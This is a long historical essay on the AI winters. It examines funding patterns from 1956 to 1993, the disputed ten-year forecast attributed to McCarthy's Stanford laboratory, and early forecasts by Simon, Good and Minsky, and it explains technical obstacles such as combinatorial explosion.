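# The history of the AI winters: the Stanford laboratory's ten-year forecast and the failure of the AI start-ups of the 1980s

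## What an AI winter is, and the outline of events from 1956 to 1993

An AI winter is a period in which money for artificial intelligence, and belief in it, fall sharply after high expectations. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to build systems with abilities people usually count as signs of intelligence, such as understanding language, learning, reasoning and solving problems. The phrase "AI winter" came from inside the field while it was prospering. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of a conference panel, records Drew McDermott of Yale saying that some researchers were already using the phrase in 1984. They modelled it on "nuclear winter", the long cold that scientists of the time feared would follow a nuclear war.

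Writers on the subject agree that an AI winter began in the late 1980s, but they disagree about an earlier one. Luke Muehlhauser, who read the standard histories for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) that some of them start a first winter around 1973, while the AI researcher Nils Nilsson writes that the field entered its "boomtimes" in 1975. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the earlier winter never happened. Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things.

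### Grants, sales, attention and people

At least four things can fall in an AI winter: research grants, company revenue, press interest and the number of researchers. They have often changed separately, and sometimes one has risen while another fell.

AI winters are usually measured by grants. Haigh points out that the insiders who wrote most of the field's histories arranged them around shifts in government funding, which makes sense, since AI had few other sponsors for decades. But different kinds of government funding can move in opposite directions. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, reports that American federal spending on AI research rose every year from 1984 to 1988, from about $106 million to $274 million. That total includes a large new military programme called Strategic Computing. It also includes basic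 research money from the Defense Department's research agency, which peaked at $44 million in 1987 and fell to $36 million in 1988. A university group that depended on this basic research money could therefore have faced cuts in 1988, when overall spending was the highest in the series.

Company revenue means sales of AI software, services and specialised computers, and there was very little of it before 1980. According to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Whatever went wrong in the 1970s can therefore hardly have been a commercial crash. Revenue is also an unreliable measure because it depends on whether sellers label their products as AI. The main product of the 1980s was the expert system, a program that applies hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow task. Haigh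 notes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the same basic idea came back in the 1990s under the name "business logic", so sales of "AI" could fall while companies went on buying rule-based software.

Press interest is easier to count. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed thirty years of New York Times coverage and found that discussion of AI rose sharply from 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. This suggests that during a winter newspapers write less about AI rather than more critically. For the earlier decades Haigh used a cruder measure, the frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in Google's collection of English texts. Its growth stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age, and then continued steadily through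 the supposed winter of the 1970s. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, shows the later part of the curve, which looks much more like a winter. The phrase's frequency spiked in the 1980s, fell steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010 was less than a third of its peak. Books take years to write and print, so the curve probably lags well behind events.

The best figures on researchers in the 1970s are the membership rolls of SIGART, the AI interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, roughly twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Joining took little commitment, and many members worked in other fields and merely thought that AI might be useful to them, so the rolls are a better measure of interest in AI than of paid posts. Still, this growth is hard to reconcile with a shrinking community. After the boom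 of the 1980s, combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the subject in large numbers. Students and young researchers suffered most because they depended on new grants.

People remember these years mainly for the grants, partly because a few laboratories received most of them. People from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so it was easy to assume that their bad decade was bad for everyone.

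### The Dartmouth workshop and the methods that followed

Artificial intelligence got its name from a grant application. In August 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, proposed a summer study with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), they asked for ten men and two months. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of their problems in a single summer. The Rockefeller Foundation, whose officers had doubts, gave $7,500, and the workshop took place in 1956.

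The linguist Emily Bender thinks the name was marketing from its first use. In Bender (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that the proposers needed a label for a varied set of problems, one that would appeal to a funder and separate their work from cybernetics, the neighbouring study of control and communication led by Norbert Wiener. The proposal does cover a wide range of topics, from language and neural networks to randomness in creative thought. Whether or not Bender is right about the whole field, the label and the techniques have partly separate histories.

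Symbolic AI was the main approach from the 1950s to the 1980s. A symbolic program follows explicit rules, written by a person, to manipulate symbols that may stand for words, objects or logical statements. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who reported on their work at Dartmouth, wrote an early symbolic program, the Logic Theorist, with the programmer J. C. Shaw. It proved theorems from Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. The rival approach, which trained networks of simulated neurons on examples, lost support in the 1960s and did not fully recover until the 2010s.

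Many of these programs found their answers by heuristic search. The program treats a problem as a starting position, a goal and a set of permitted steps, and looks for a sequence of steps that leads from the start to the goal. Trying every sequence is practical only for small problems, because with ten possible steps at each point there are a million sequences six steps long. So the programmer adds heuristics, rules of thumb that the program uses to pick promising steps and skip the rest, at the risk of missing the solution.

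McCarthy developed the programming language Lisp for this kind of work in 1958. Its basic unit is the list, which can hold a formula, a proof or a plan. Because a Lisp program is itself a list, one program can examine and alter another. Lisp became the usual language of American AI research, and in the 1980s several companies sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp efficiently.

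### ARPA and the laboratories it paid for

Private money funded the Dartmouth workshop, and the first university projects were small. McCarthy and Minsky started their AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1950s with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. They also had some graduate students whom another laboratory was already supporting.

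AI research grew in scale when the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972 with the addition of "Defense") began funding it. In 1962 ARPA set up the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. The office funded many kinds of computing research, including graphics and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. Licklider included AI because he thought the military would need it for advanced command-and-control systems. The National Research Council credits IPTO with turning AI from a collection of small projects into a large and visible field. At MIT, for example, the ARPA-funded Project MAC had about $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives.

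Four places received most of the money:

- MIT, where Minsky led the AI group after McCarthy left.
- Stanford University, where McCarthy founded what became the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL).
- The Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, the home of Newell and Simon, which became Carnegie Mellon University in 1967.
- The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation that later separated from the university. It opened an AI centre in 1966 and built a mobile robot called Shakey.

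The National Research Council names MIT and Carnegie as the early academic centres of AI, with Stanford as the third. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that most of ARPA's early AI money went to MIT and Stanford, and that Carnegie did not receive substantial sums until the 1970s. Both accounts can be true, since Carnegie's Newell and Simon did their early work largely on Air Force and Navy money. Haigh also repeats an estimate that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. He gives no figures for it, but nobody disputes that funding was highly concentrated, so a policy change in one government office could affect most of the leading American AI researchers at once.

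The first famous forecast in this history dates from the beginnings of the Stanford laboratory, for which sources give different dates. According to the National Research Council, McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 to create the laboratory. Stanford's own timeline has him joining the faculty in 1962 and lists him as head of the laboratory under 1965. The work began in 1963 as the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project, which was later renamed a laboratory.

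### Chronology, 1956 to 1993

Most of the dates below come from the National Research Council. The 1966, 1979 and 1987 dates come from Haigh's columns, the first of which appeared in Communications of the ACM in 2023. The date of the 1981 Japanese announcement comes from Muehlhauser.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | Researchers meet at Dartmouth College for the summer workshop on artificial intelligence |
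| 1962 | ARPA opens its Information Processing Techniques Office |
| 1963 | McCarthy starts the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project |
| 1966 | ALPAC, a scientific committee advising US government agencies, reports on machine translation |
| 1969 | Congress passes the Mansfield Amendment, restricting the research that the Defense Department may support |
| 1971 | ARPA begins a five-year programme on speech understanding |
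| 1973 | Sir James Lighthill's survey of AI research appears in Britain |
| 1979 | Researchers found the American Association for Artificial Intelligence |
| 1981 | Japan announces its ten-year Fifth Generation computer project |
| 1983 | DARPA announces Strategic Computing, also on a ten-year plan |
| 1984 | A panel at the American association's meeting in Austin, Texas, discusses the risk of an "AI winter" |
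| 1987 | DARPA abandons its autonomous land vehicle, a flagship of Strategic Computing |
| 1993 | Strategic Computing comes to the end of its ten years |

### Two dates that need checking

In the short version of the story, McCarthy predicted in 1964 that there would be a thinking machine within ten years, and the AI start-ups collapsed in 1984.

The earlier date may come from a published summary of *Optimism as Artificial Intelligence Pioneers Reunite* (2009), by the New York Times reporter John Markoff, which places McCarthy's pronouncement 45 years before December 2009. The summary is weak evidence for a particular year, and it leaves open what McCarthy promised, in what words and to whom. The later date is the year of McDermott's panel, so later accounts may have confused a warning of failure with the failure itself. That date also fits poorly with the common view that the winter began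 towards the end of the decade. Both dates need checking against documents of the time.

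## What the Stanford laboratory and its contemporaries predicted

The usual source for the Stanford forecast is *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec dated the project to 1963 and wrote that McCarthy was aiming for a fully intelligent machine within ten years, a goal that Moravec called "then-plausible". Moravec knew McCarthy and his colleagues from his time as a graduate student at the laboratory in the 1970s, but he was a schoolboy in 1963 and must have heard the story from others. Muehlhauser, who looked up the originals of many early AI forecasts, quotes only Moravec for this one.

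John Markoff's account is slightly different. His 2009 New York Times article traces the ten-year estimate to McCarthy's first proposal to ARPA, which would mean that McCarthy gave it to the people he was asking for money. In a later interview, Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), Markoff said only that McCarthy "thought this could be done within a decade", where "this" meant building a machine that could simulate human capabilities. That statement leaves open whether McCarthy promised it to anyone.

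### The search for the first proposal

McCarthy arrived at Stanford in the autumn of 1962 and soon asked Licklider for money. *An Interview with John McCarthy*, by the historian Aspray (1989), gives his account of what followed. Licklider was reluctant because they had been close at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a consulting firm near Boston. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal to outside reviewers. Licklider did not, but eventually gave him a small contract.

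ARPA's funding began on 15 June 1963 and at first supported six people. SAILDART, an online archive of the laboratory's backup tapes, gives the same date for the start of the project, which had one small computer, a PDP-1, in a building on the Stanford campus. The first proposal must therefore have been written between autumn 1962 and June 1963. If it contained a ten-year forecast, the machine was due by about the middle of 1973.

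The year 1964 does not fit this well. McCarthy's next big request to ARPA came in March 1965. *Proposal for Expansion of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (McCarthy, 1965) asked for more support, and Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who had just joined McCarthy, helped with the request. McCarthy told Aspray that he probably did not apply for a larger computer until Ivan Sutherland had taken over from Licklider at ARPA's computing office. Sutherland took over in 1964, so McCarthy may have started on the request that year. More likely, 1964 comes from the round figure of 45 years in the summary of Markoff's article.

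Nobody has found the ten-year forecast in a document from the 1960s. The 1965 proposal survives at Stanford, in box 3, folder 26 of Feigenbaum's papers, and is open to researchers. The 1963 proposal is harder to trace. McCarthy told Aspray in 1989 that his old proposals still existed but that finding them would take a lot of work. Aspray put ARPA's own files at only 56 cartons for twenty-five years of operation. Until somebody finds the 1963 proposal, the evidence for the forecast comes from two writers who were not involved at the time, and nobody can be sure of the wording.

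McCarthy did remember one promise. He told Aspray that in his "first proposal" he had said the group would be assembling a Heathkit in a couple of years. A Heathkit was a box of electronic parts that hobbyists soldered together at home to make, for example, a radio. McCarthy expected to buy mechanical arms like those used to handle radioactive material, and did not know that progress on them had stopped after the Second World War. "One only recognizes the difficulties that one can immediately see," he said.

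This may have been the 1965 proposal rather than the 1963 one, because McCarthy had just explained why he wanted a large computer and why he had turned to robotics, and both came after the first contract. Either way, two years was far too short. By the spring of 1967 the laboratory had a simple system that used a camera to locate blocks on a table and stacked them by size. By 1973 its arm could assemble an automobile water pump, with the tools in fixed places and the screws in a feeder. McCarthy said in 1989 that nobody had yet made a robot wire and solder a Heathkit.

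McCarthy may have forecast a thinking machine within ten years. It would have been in character, since he called his hopes for the Dartmouth workshop "very much over optimistic" in *Oral History of John McCarthy* (Nilsson, 2007). But he also described the first ARPA grant as "fairly moderate", and it is hard to see why he would have needed to promise so much for a project of six people. Even if he made the forecast, it was probably not a condition of the contract. By his account, researchers sent ARPA a detailed proposal, but the contract's statement of work was always very short.

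### McCarthy's own estimates, from 1964 to 2007

The earliest estimate in McCarthy's own words, written on 15 June 1964, exactly a year after the ARPA money began, is cautious. *Computer Control of a Machine for Exploring Mars* (McCarthy, 1964) discusses a 5,000-pound lander called Beagle, which General Electric had studied for a landing in 1969 or 1971. The company had planned a stationary machine, but McCarthy wanted it to move around, with one computer running all the experiments. Radio signals would take between about six and twenty-five minutes to go to Mars and back, so nobody on Earth could steer it directly, and the computer would have to find its own way past obstacles.

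McCarthy reasoned that if researchers completely solved the problem of artificial intelligence, such a machine could work without any control from Earth and send back everything that a large manned expedition could find out. He then wrote that results comparable to manned exploration were "very unlikely" within the next twenty years, which means before 1984. He also listed three things he did not expect AI to make feasible by 1970:

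- Giving the program people's ideas of what is interesting.
- Defining life well enough for the machine to recognise any form of it.
- Making the program adapt to any terrain without further instruction. His examples were swamps and mountains.

This is hard to reconcile with a forecast of a fully intelligent machine by 1973. McCarthy introduced the twenty years by talking about solving the AI problem, so the figure does not seem to reflect only the difficulty of fitting an intelligent machine on a spacecraft, where the computer had to weigh about 100 pounds and run on about 40 watts. A bigger computer in a laboratory would not have helped him define life. He was more hopeful about simpler tasks, and thought that existing programs could recognise types of terrain and obstacles, or nearly could, if people on Earth helped when the machine got stuck. NASA never tested this, because it cancelled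 the programme in 1967.

ARPA partly paid for the work behind the Mars memo. McCarthy may have told the agency in 1963 to expect a thinking machine in ten years, but the memo he put his name to a year later was much more cautious.

The next estimate comes from notes of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project (1972), which carry McCarthy's initials and the date 30 December 1972. By then the supposed ten years had about six months left. McCarthy wrote the notes to justify further DARPA support. He wrote that nobody was close to the field's ultimate goal, programs with all the intellectual abilities of humans. Machines did much better than people at tasks that needed only mechanisms researchers understood, he explained, but most human abilities also needed mechanisms they did not understand. He estimated that human-level intelligence would take "between five years and five hundred years".

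The range is so wide because McCarthy thought the field needed at least one "major stroke of genius", after which the rest might take only a few years or might take many more discoveries, one after another. He thought researchers had not yet identified all the main problems, so there was no way to tell which. He compared AI to physics, chemistry and mathematics, as a long-term research project that would keep making useful advances along the way.

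These are only notes, and he may have changed the passage before anything went to DARPA. But a shorter estimate would presumably have been more useful in asking for money, which is a reason to think this one was sincere. Around the same time, the laboratory described its record in more practical terms in a proposal (Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project, 1975). The file is dated 1975, but the text is from shortly before the tenth anniversary. It lists work such as vision programs that identified objects in three-dimensional scenes.

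In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. In 1978 he gave the same range for domestic robots. The 1977 article was the earliest example Muehlhauser could find, but the notes of December 1972 show that McCarthy held this view at least four years earlier.

McCarthy had not changed his mind by 2007, when he was eighty. He told Nilsson that human-level AI was "quite likely to be a long term proposition", because it required new ideas and nobody could know when those would come. He said that mathematical logic, his own approach since the 1950s, had led people to expect quick success, as had neural networks. He was unimpressed by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chapter on AI in *The Singularity Is Near* seemed to him to consist mainly of references to demonstrations.

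### Simon and Newell

For the other famous forecasts, the original wording survives. Herbert Simon gave a talk to operations researchers in November 1957 and published it with Allen Newell the following year. They made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out of the competition.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
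3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Simon also said in the talk that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He expected that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. He gave no more specific date, but as Muehlhauser points out, the four ten-year predictions suggest he was thinking of decades rather than centuries.

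Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the first generation of AI scientists expected a few great principles to lie behind all intelligent behaviour. These researchers thought they could find those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. If they had been right, a program that played champion chess would have been close to a thinking machine. According to the journalist Harvey Newquist, they also expected to find out within a matter of years how people think.

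In his best-known sentence, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually read this as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser doubts this reading because, in context, Simon was using the economic idea of comparative advantage to explain how people and machines would divide work.

Suppose a machine is a hundred times as productive as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at driving a digger. By the principle of comparative advantage, it makes sense to give the bookkeeping to machines and leave the digging to people, even though the machine is better at both. Simon thought people would keep jobs that involved handling rough and irregular surroundings, along with some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services. He expected people to be only "somewhat less involved" in the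 day-to-day work of an organisation.

Quoted alone, the sentence gives the false impression that Simon expected machines to have replaced everybody by 1980. He wrote that machines would be technologically able to do any work, but that people would still do some of it for economic reasons. Comparative advantage applies even when one side is better at everything, so the economic point does not change his forecast of what machines would be able to do by 1980, which was wrong.

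### Good and Minsky

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and Second World War codebreaker, was unusual in giving margins of error. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, a range of about 1972 to 1989. His guess was conditional on people building one within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

Good also expected a sufficiently capable machine to design a better one, leading to an "explosion" in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. In 1962 he predicted this would happen in 1978 and estimated the cost at around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He reasoned that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had been human for only about a million of those years. He inferred that the main difficulty was building something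 with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought researchers could then get from the lizard to the baby with many times the money, and to a baby Newton with slightly more. They could educate this Newton and ask him to design better machines.

The lizard was a sensible choice in one way, because lizards cannot play draughts and Good was therefore not assuming that skill at board games would lead to everything else. But he offered no evidence that the later steps would depend mostly on money. He soon became less optimistic. In 1965 he thought a machine far more intelligent than the cleverest person was more probable than not within the twentieth century. In 1970 he gave a date of about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen years later than the central date he had given in 1962.

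Marvin Minsky was vaguer about dates. In 1961, at the age of 33, he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the reach of machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he expected this between 1992 and 1997.

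### The Life article

The boldest forecast of the period is also the least reliable. In 1970 Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, the mobile robot at SRI. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself and reach genius level within a few months. Darrach added that other researchers thought this too optimistic and often estimated fifteen years instead.

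Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser collected the evidence from histories of the field. McCorduck reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and the historian Daniel Crevier says he objected as soon as he saw the quotation in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, complained that Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office though he had never seen a demonstration. The laboratory had been changing computers throughout Darrach's visit.

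The article has other mistakes that anyone can check. Darrach spelled the robot's name "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, but Crevier says it could barely manage a straight corridor.

Minsky had a reason to deny an embarrassing quotation, so his word alone would not settle the matter. But Darrach was careless with facts, and three to eight years is far shorter than the generation Minsky had allowed in 1967. Minsky's group was also describing goals to its sponsor at about that time that were ambitious but far short of a machine that plays office politics. The M.I.T. Artificial Intelligence Project's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* names immediate goals such as machines that handle objects by sight and programs that understand written language.

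Minsky later said that around 1970 he had agreed with McCarthy, whose estimate he remembered as four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not confirm this, because the earliest evidence he had was from 1977 for McCarthy's range and from 1981 for Minsky's agreement. McCarthy's 1972 notes make the recollection more believable, because they show that McCarthy held this view within about two years of the Life article, but they do not prove that Minsky shared it then.

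### How the forecasts turned out

The table sets each forecast against its due date. The entries for the Stanford project and Life are attributions, for the reasons above.

| Forecast | Due | What had happened by then | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957–58: computer is world chess champion | 1967–68 | MIT's program Mac Hack played at amateur level | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
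| Simon and Newell: computer proves an important new theorem | 1967–68 | Programs mostly proved theorems that people already knew | A program solved the Robbins problem in algebra in 1996; AI has since proved famous open conjectures |
| Simon and Newell: critics accept computer music | 1967–68 | Computers had composed music, but few critics took it seriously | AI songs have reached the sales charts; critics disagree about their worth |
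| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories are programs | 1967–68 | Some were | Computer models are common, but many theories are still in words |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Machines did narrow, well-defined tasks | AI does much office and technical work; robots are behind at manual work |
| Good, 1962: machines take over science and design better machines | 1978 | Nothing close | AI does part of the research on new AI, under human direction |
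| Stanford project, 1963 (attributed to McCarthy): fully intelligent machine | 1973 | McCarthy wrote in late 1972 that nobody was close | Researchers disagree about whether current AI counts |
| McCarthy, 1964: machines very unlikely to match a manned Mars expedition within twenty years | 1984 | Correct: two stationary Viking landers had reached Mars | Rovers avoid obstacles by themselves; people plan most of their work |
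| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | About 1992–97 | Programs did well in narrow fields | AI matches specialists in many fields; whether the problem is solved is in dispute |
| Life, 1970 (attributed to Minsky): average human intelligence | 1973–78 | Nothing close | AI can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes; people still grease the cars |

None of the forecasts of success came true on time, though Simon's fourth prediction is hard to score because "most theories" is so vague. Some dates were far off. Chess took forty years instead of ten, and Deep Blue could do nothing else when it won, so the idea that great chess would reveal the principles of all intelligence was also wrong. Simon did better in 1960 on which jobs would be hard to automate, as robots still have trouble with rough surroundings more than sixty years later.

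McCarthy's pessimistic forecast about Mars is the only one in the table that proved correct by its due date. Pessimistic forecasts are easier to get right, since most ambitious technology does not arrive within twenty years.

### How common the optimism was

Famous forecasts are a poor guide to what most researchers believed, because people remember and repeat the bold ones. Licklider, who gave McCarthy his first contract, had been more careful. His widely read 1960 paper, "Man-Computer Symbiosis", cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Until then, he argued, people and computers should work closely together. He expected the partnership to have about fifteen useful years, but added that it might be ten or 500. If McCarthy did promise him a thinking machine by 1973, that date was earlier than the estimate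 Licklider had already published.

Some companies and scientists avoided AI. McCarthy told Aspray that IBM, which had done some of the earliest AI research, shut it down in 1959. He blamed one opponent who thought AI could never work and a worry that machines as smart as people would hurt the company's image. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of respectability.

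The best evidence about researchers themselves is a survey from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results the next year. The survey covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it, and one question was when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the answers as follows:

| Expected time to human-level AI, from 1972 | Date | Share of answers |
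|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Nearly three quarters of the respondents expected to wait more than twenty years, so by 1972 a forecast of ten years was well outside the majority view. The most common answer was more than fifty years, but 59% thought human-level AI would arrive within fifty. That was still very ambitious for a field that was sixteen years old and, in McCarthy's opinion that year, had not yet identified its main problems.

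The respondents had chosen to work on machine intelligence or a closely related field, so they were probably more hopeful than computer scientists in general. The survey also did not measure how confident they were, so someone who answered "20 years" might have been almost certain or just guessing.

The survey cannot show what researchers thought in 1963. By 1972 they had seen the chess and theorem-proving predictions fail, and had spent years working on problems that turned out harder than they looked. Some of the cautious respondents may have been optimists ten years earlier, as Good was. The 1972 survey is the earliest Muehlhauser found, and he knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

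## Why ten years was not enough: the technical obstacles

The optimists of the late 1950s and early 1960s could point to working programs, some of which did things people had thought required an educated mind. Researchers ran into trouble when they tried the same methods on larger or messier problems.

### The programs that made a decade look plausible

The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that implied it, either directly or through another statement that the program then had to prove too. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*. For one of them, theorem 2.85, it found a new and better proof, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*.

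Newell, Shaw and Simon designed their next program, the General Problem Solver, to work on many kinds of problem. The program compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If it could not yet carry out that operation, it first worked on the smaller goal of making the operation possible. A driver with a flat battery reasons in much the same way. The car needs a battery and a garage has batteries, so the next step is to telephone the garage. The program solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which three of each must cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. According to the memorial *Allen Newell*, from the National Academies Press, the General Problem Solver set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade.

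Other programs did schoolwork and played games. James Slagle's program at MIT solved 84 of 86 calculus problems in 1961. Three years later Daniel Bobrow, also at MIT, wrote one that turned algebra problems in simple English into equations and solved them. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a draughts program that improved with practice and beat a former champion of Connecticut.

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give computers the problem-solving power needed to fulfil their ten-year predictions. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, collected and checked claims of this kind. Dreyfus (1965) reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the chess program on which Newell, Shaw and Simon based their claim was still full of bugs at the time, and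 that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not doing so by 1963.

These early successes were a poor basis for extrapolation because the tasks were small and completely specified. The missionaries and cannibals puzzle has only 32 possible arrangements, counting the boat's position and including those the rules forbid. The logic was also easier than it looked. The logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics, using a mechanical procedure that always works for that branch of logic. But *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) predicted that machines would go on from such tasks to almost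 everything people think about.

After the first programs, Newell worked increasingly on their limitations and inflexibility, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024). In December 1962, half a year before ARPA's money reached Stanford, he discussed the problems of organising such programs and admitted that most of these problems were at least partly unsolved.

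### Combinatorial explosion

In a search, the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. In a typical chess position a player has about 35 legal moves, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. Looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means examining 35⁴ lines of play, or about 1.5 million, and looking eight moves ahead means about 2.25 trillion. At 1,000 positions a second, a generous estimate for the 1960s, the shorter search takes 25 minutes and the longer one about 71 years.

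A program can skip many of these lines without missing the best move. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that another move lets the opponent win a rook. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. It works best if the program happens to try the strongest moves first, which reduces the number of positions it must examine to roughly twice the square root of the full number.

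| Single moves ahead | Lines of play | Time at 1,000 a second | Time with the best possible pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 25 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 21 days | 1.4 minutes |
| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 71 years | 50 minutes |
| 12 | 3.4 million trillion | 107 million years | 43 days |

Pruning cuts the search time enormously, but it still goes up 35-fold for every two extra moves the program looks ahead. Without pruning, even a computer a million times as fast can look only about four single moves further ahead in the same time.

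Researchers knew from the beginning that a machine could not feasibly check every possible sequence of moves. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, assumed 30 legal moves per position and 40 moves for each side, and calculated that there were 10¹²⁰ possible games. He wrote that a machine checking one game every microsecond would take more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. He proposed that the machine look only a few moves ahead and then score the position by factors such as the number and value of the pieces.

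McCarthy made the same point in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, a reply to Lighthill's 1973 survey, which had treated the combinatorial explosion as a recent disappointment. McCarthy admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics.

Chess illustrates why general heuristics were disappointing. A program that never considers giving up its queen saves a lot of time, but occasionally giving up the queen wins the game. Newell's first solution was to have the machine consider queen sacrifices now and then at random. Dreyfus objected that it should consider them when they are relevant. Recognizing when they are relevant requires some understanding of chess, which does not help a program prove a theorem or plan a journey. So programmers had to find new heuristics for each subject, and they relied less and less on the general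 method.

In the early 1970s computer scientists found a mathematical reason for some of these difficulties. One problem they studied was whether any combination of true and false statements could satisfy a given list of conditions. With 50 statements there are about a million billion combinations, and a computer that tries a million a second needs 36 years to try them all. Each further statement doubles the time. Yet a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. In 1971 Stephen Cook of the University of Toronto showed that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Problems with this property are called NP-complete, and in 1972 Richard Karp of Berkeley identified 21 of them, including problems in scheduling and packing.

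Nobody had a fast method for any of these problems, and most computer scientists came to believe that none existed. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that this dashed hopes of ingenious breakthroughs, because AI researchers found NP-complete problems, or worse ones, in planning, learning, reasoning and games. But NP-completeness concerns methods that solve every case exactly. People cannot do that either, and they manage with good enough answers to the cases they meet. NP-completeness was therefore a good reason to give up on a general, perfect problem solver, but a much weaker reason to think that human-level AI was far away.

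### Background knowledge

Bobrow's algebra program could solve a problem about customers and advertisements without any information about what a customer was. It treated "the number of customers" as the name of an unknown number. This works in algebra, but the meaning of most language depends on facts that nobody mentions.

The best-known example comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher who had been the first full-time researcher in machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a story about a little boy who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Readers immediately choose the enclosure because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. A translation program had both meanings in its dictionary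 but no information about sizes. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to choose correctly.

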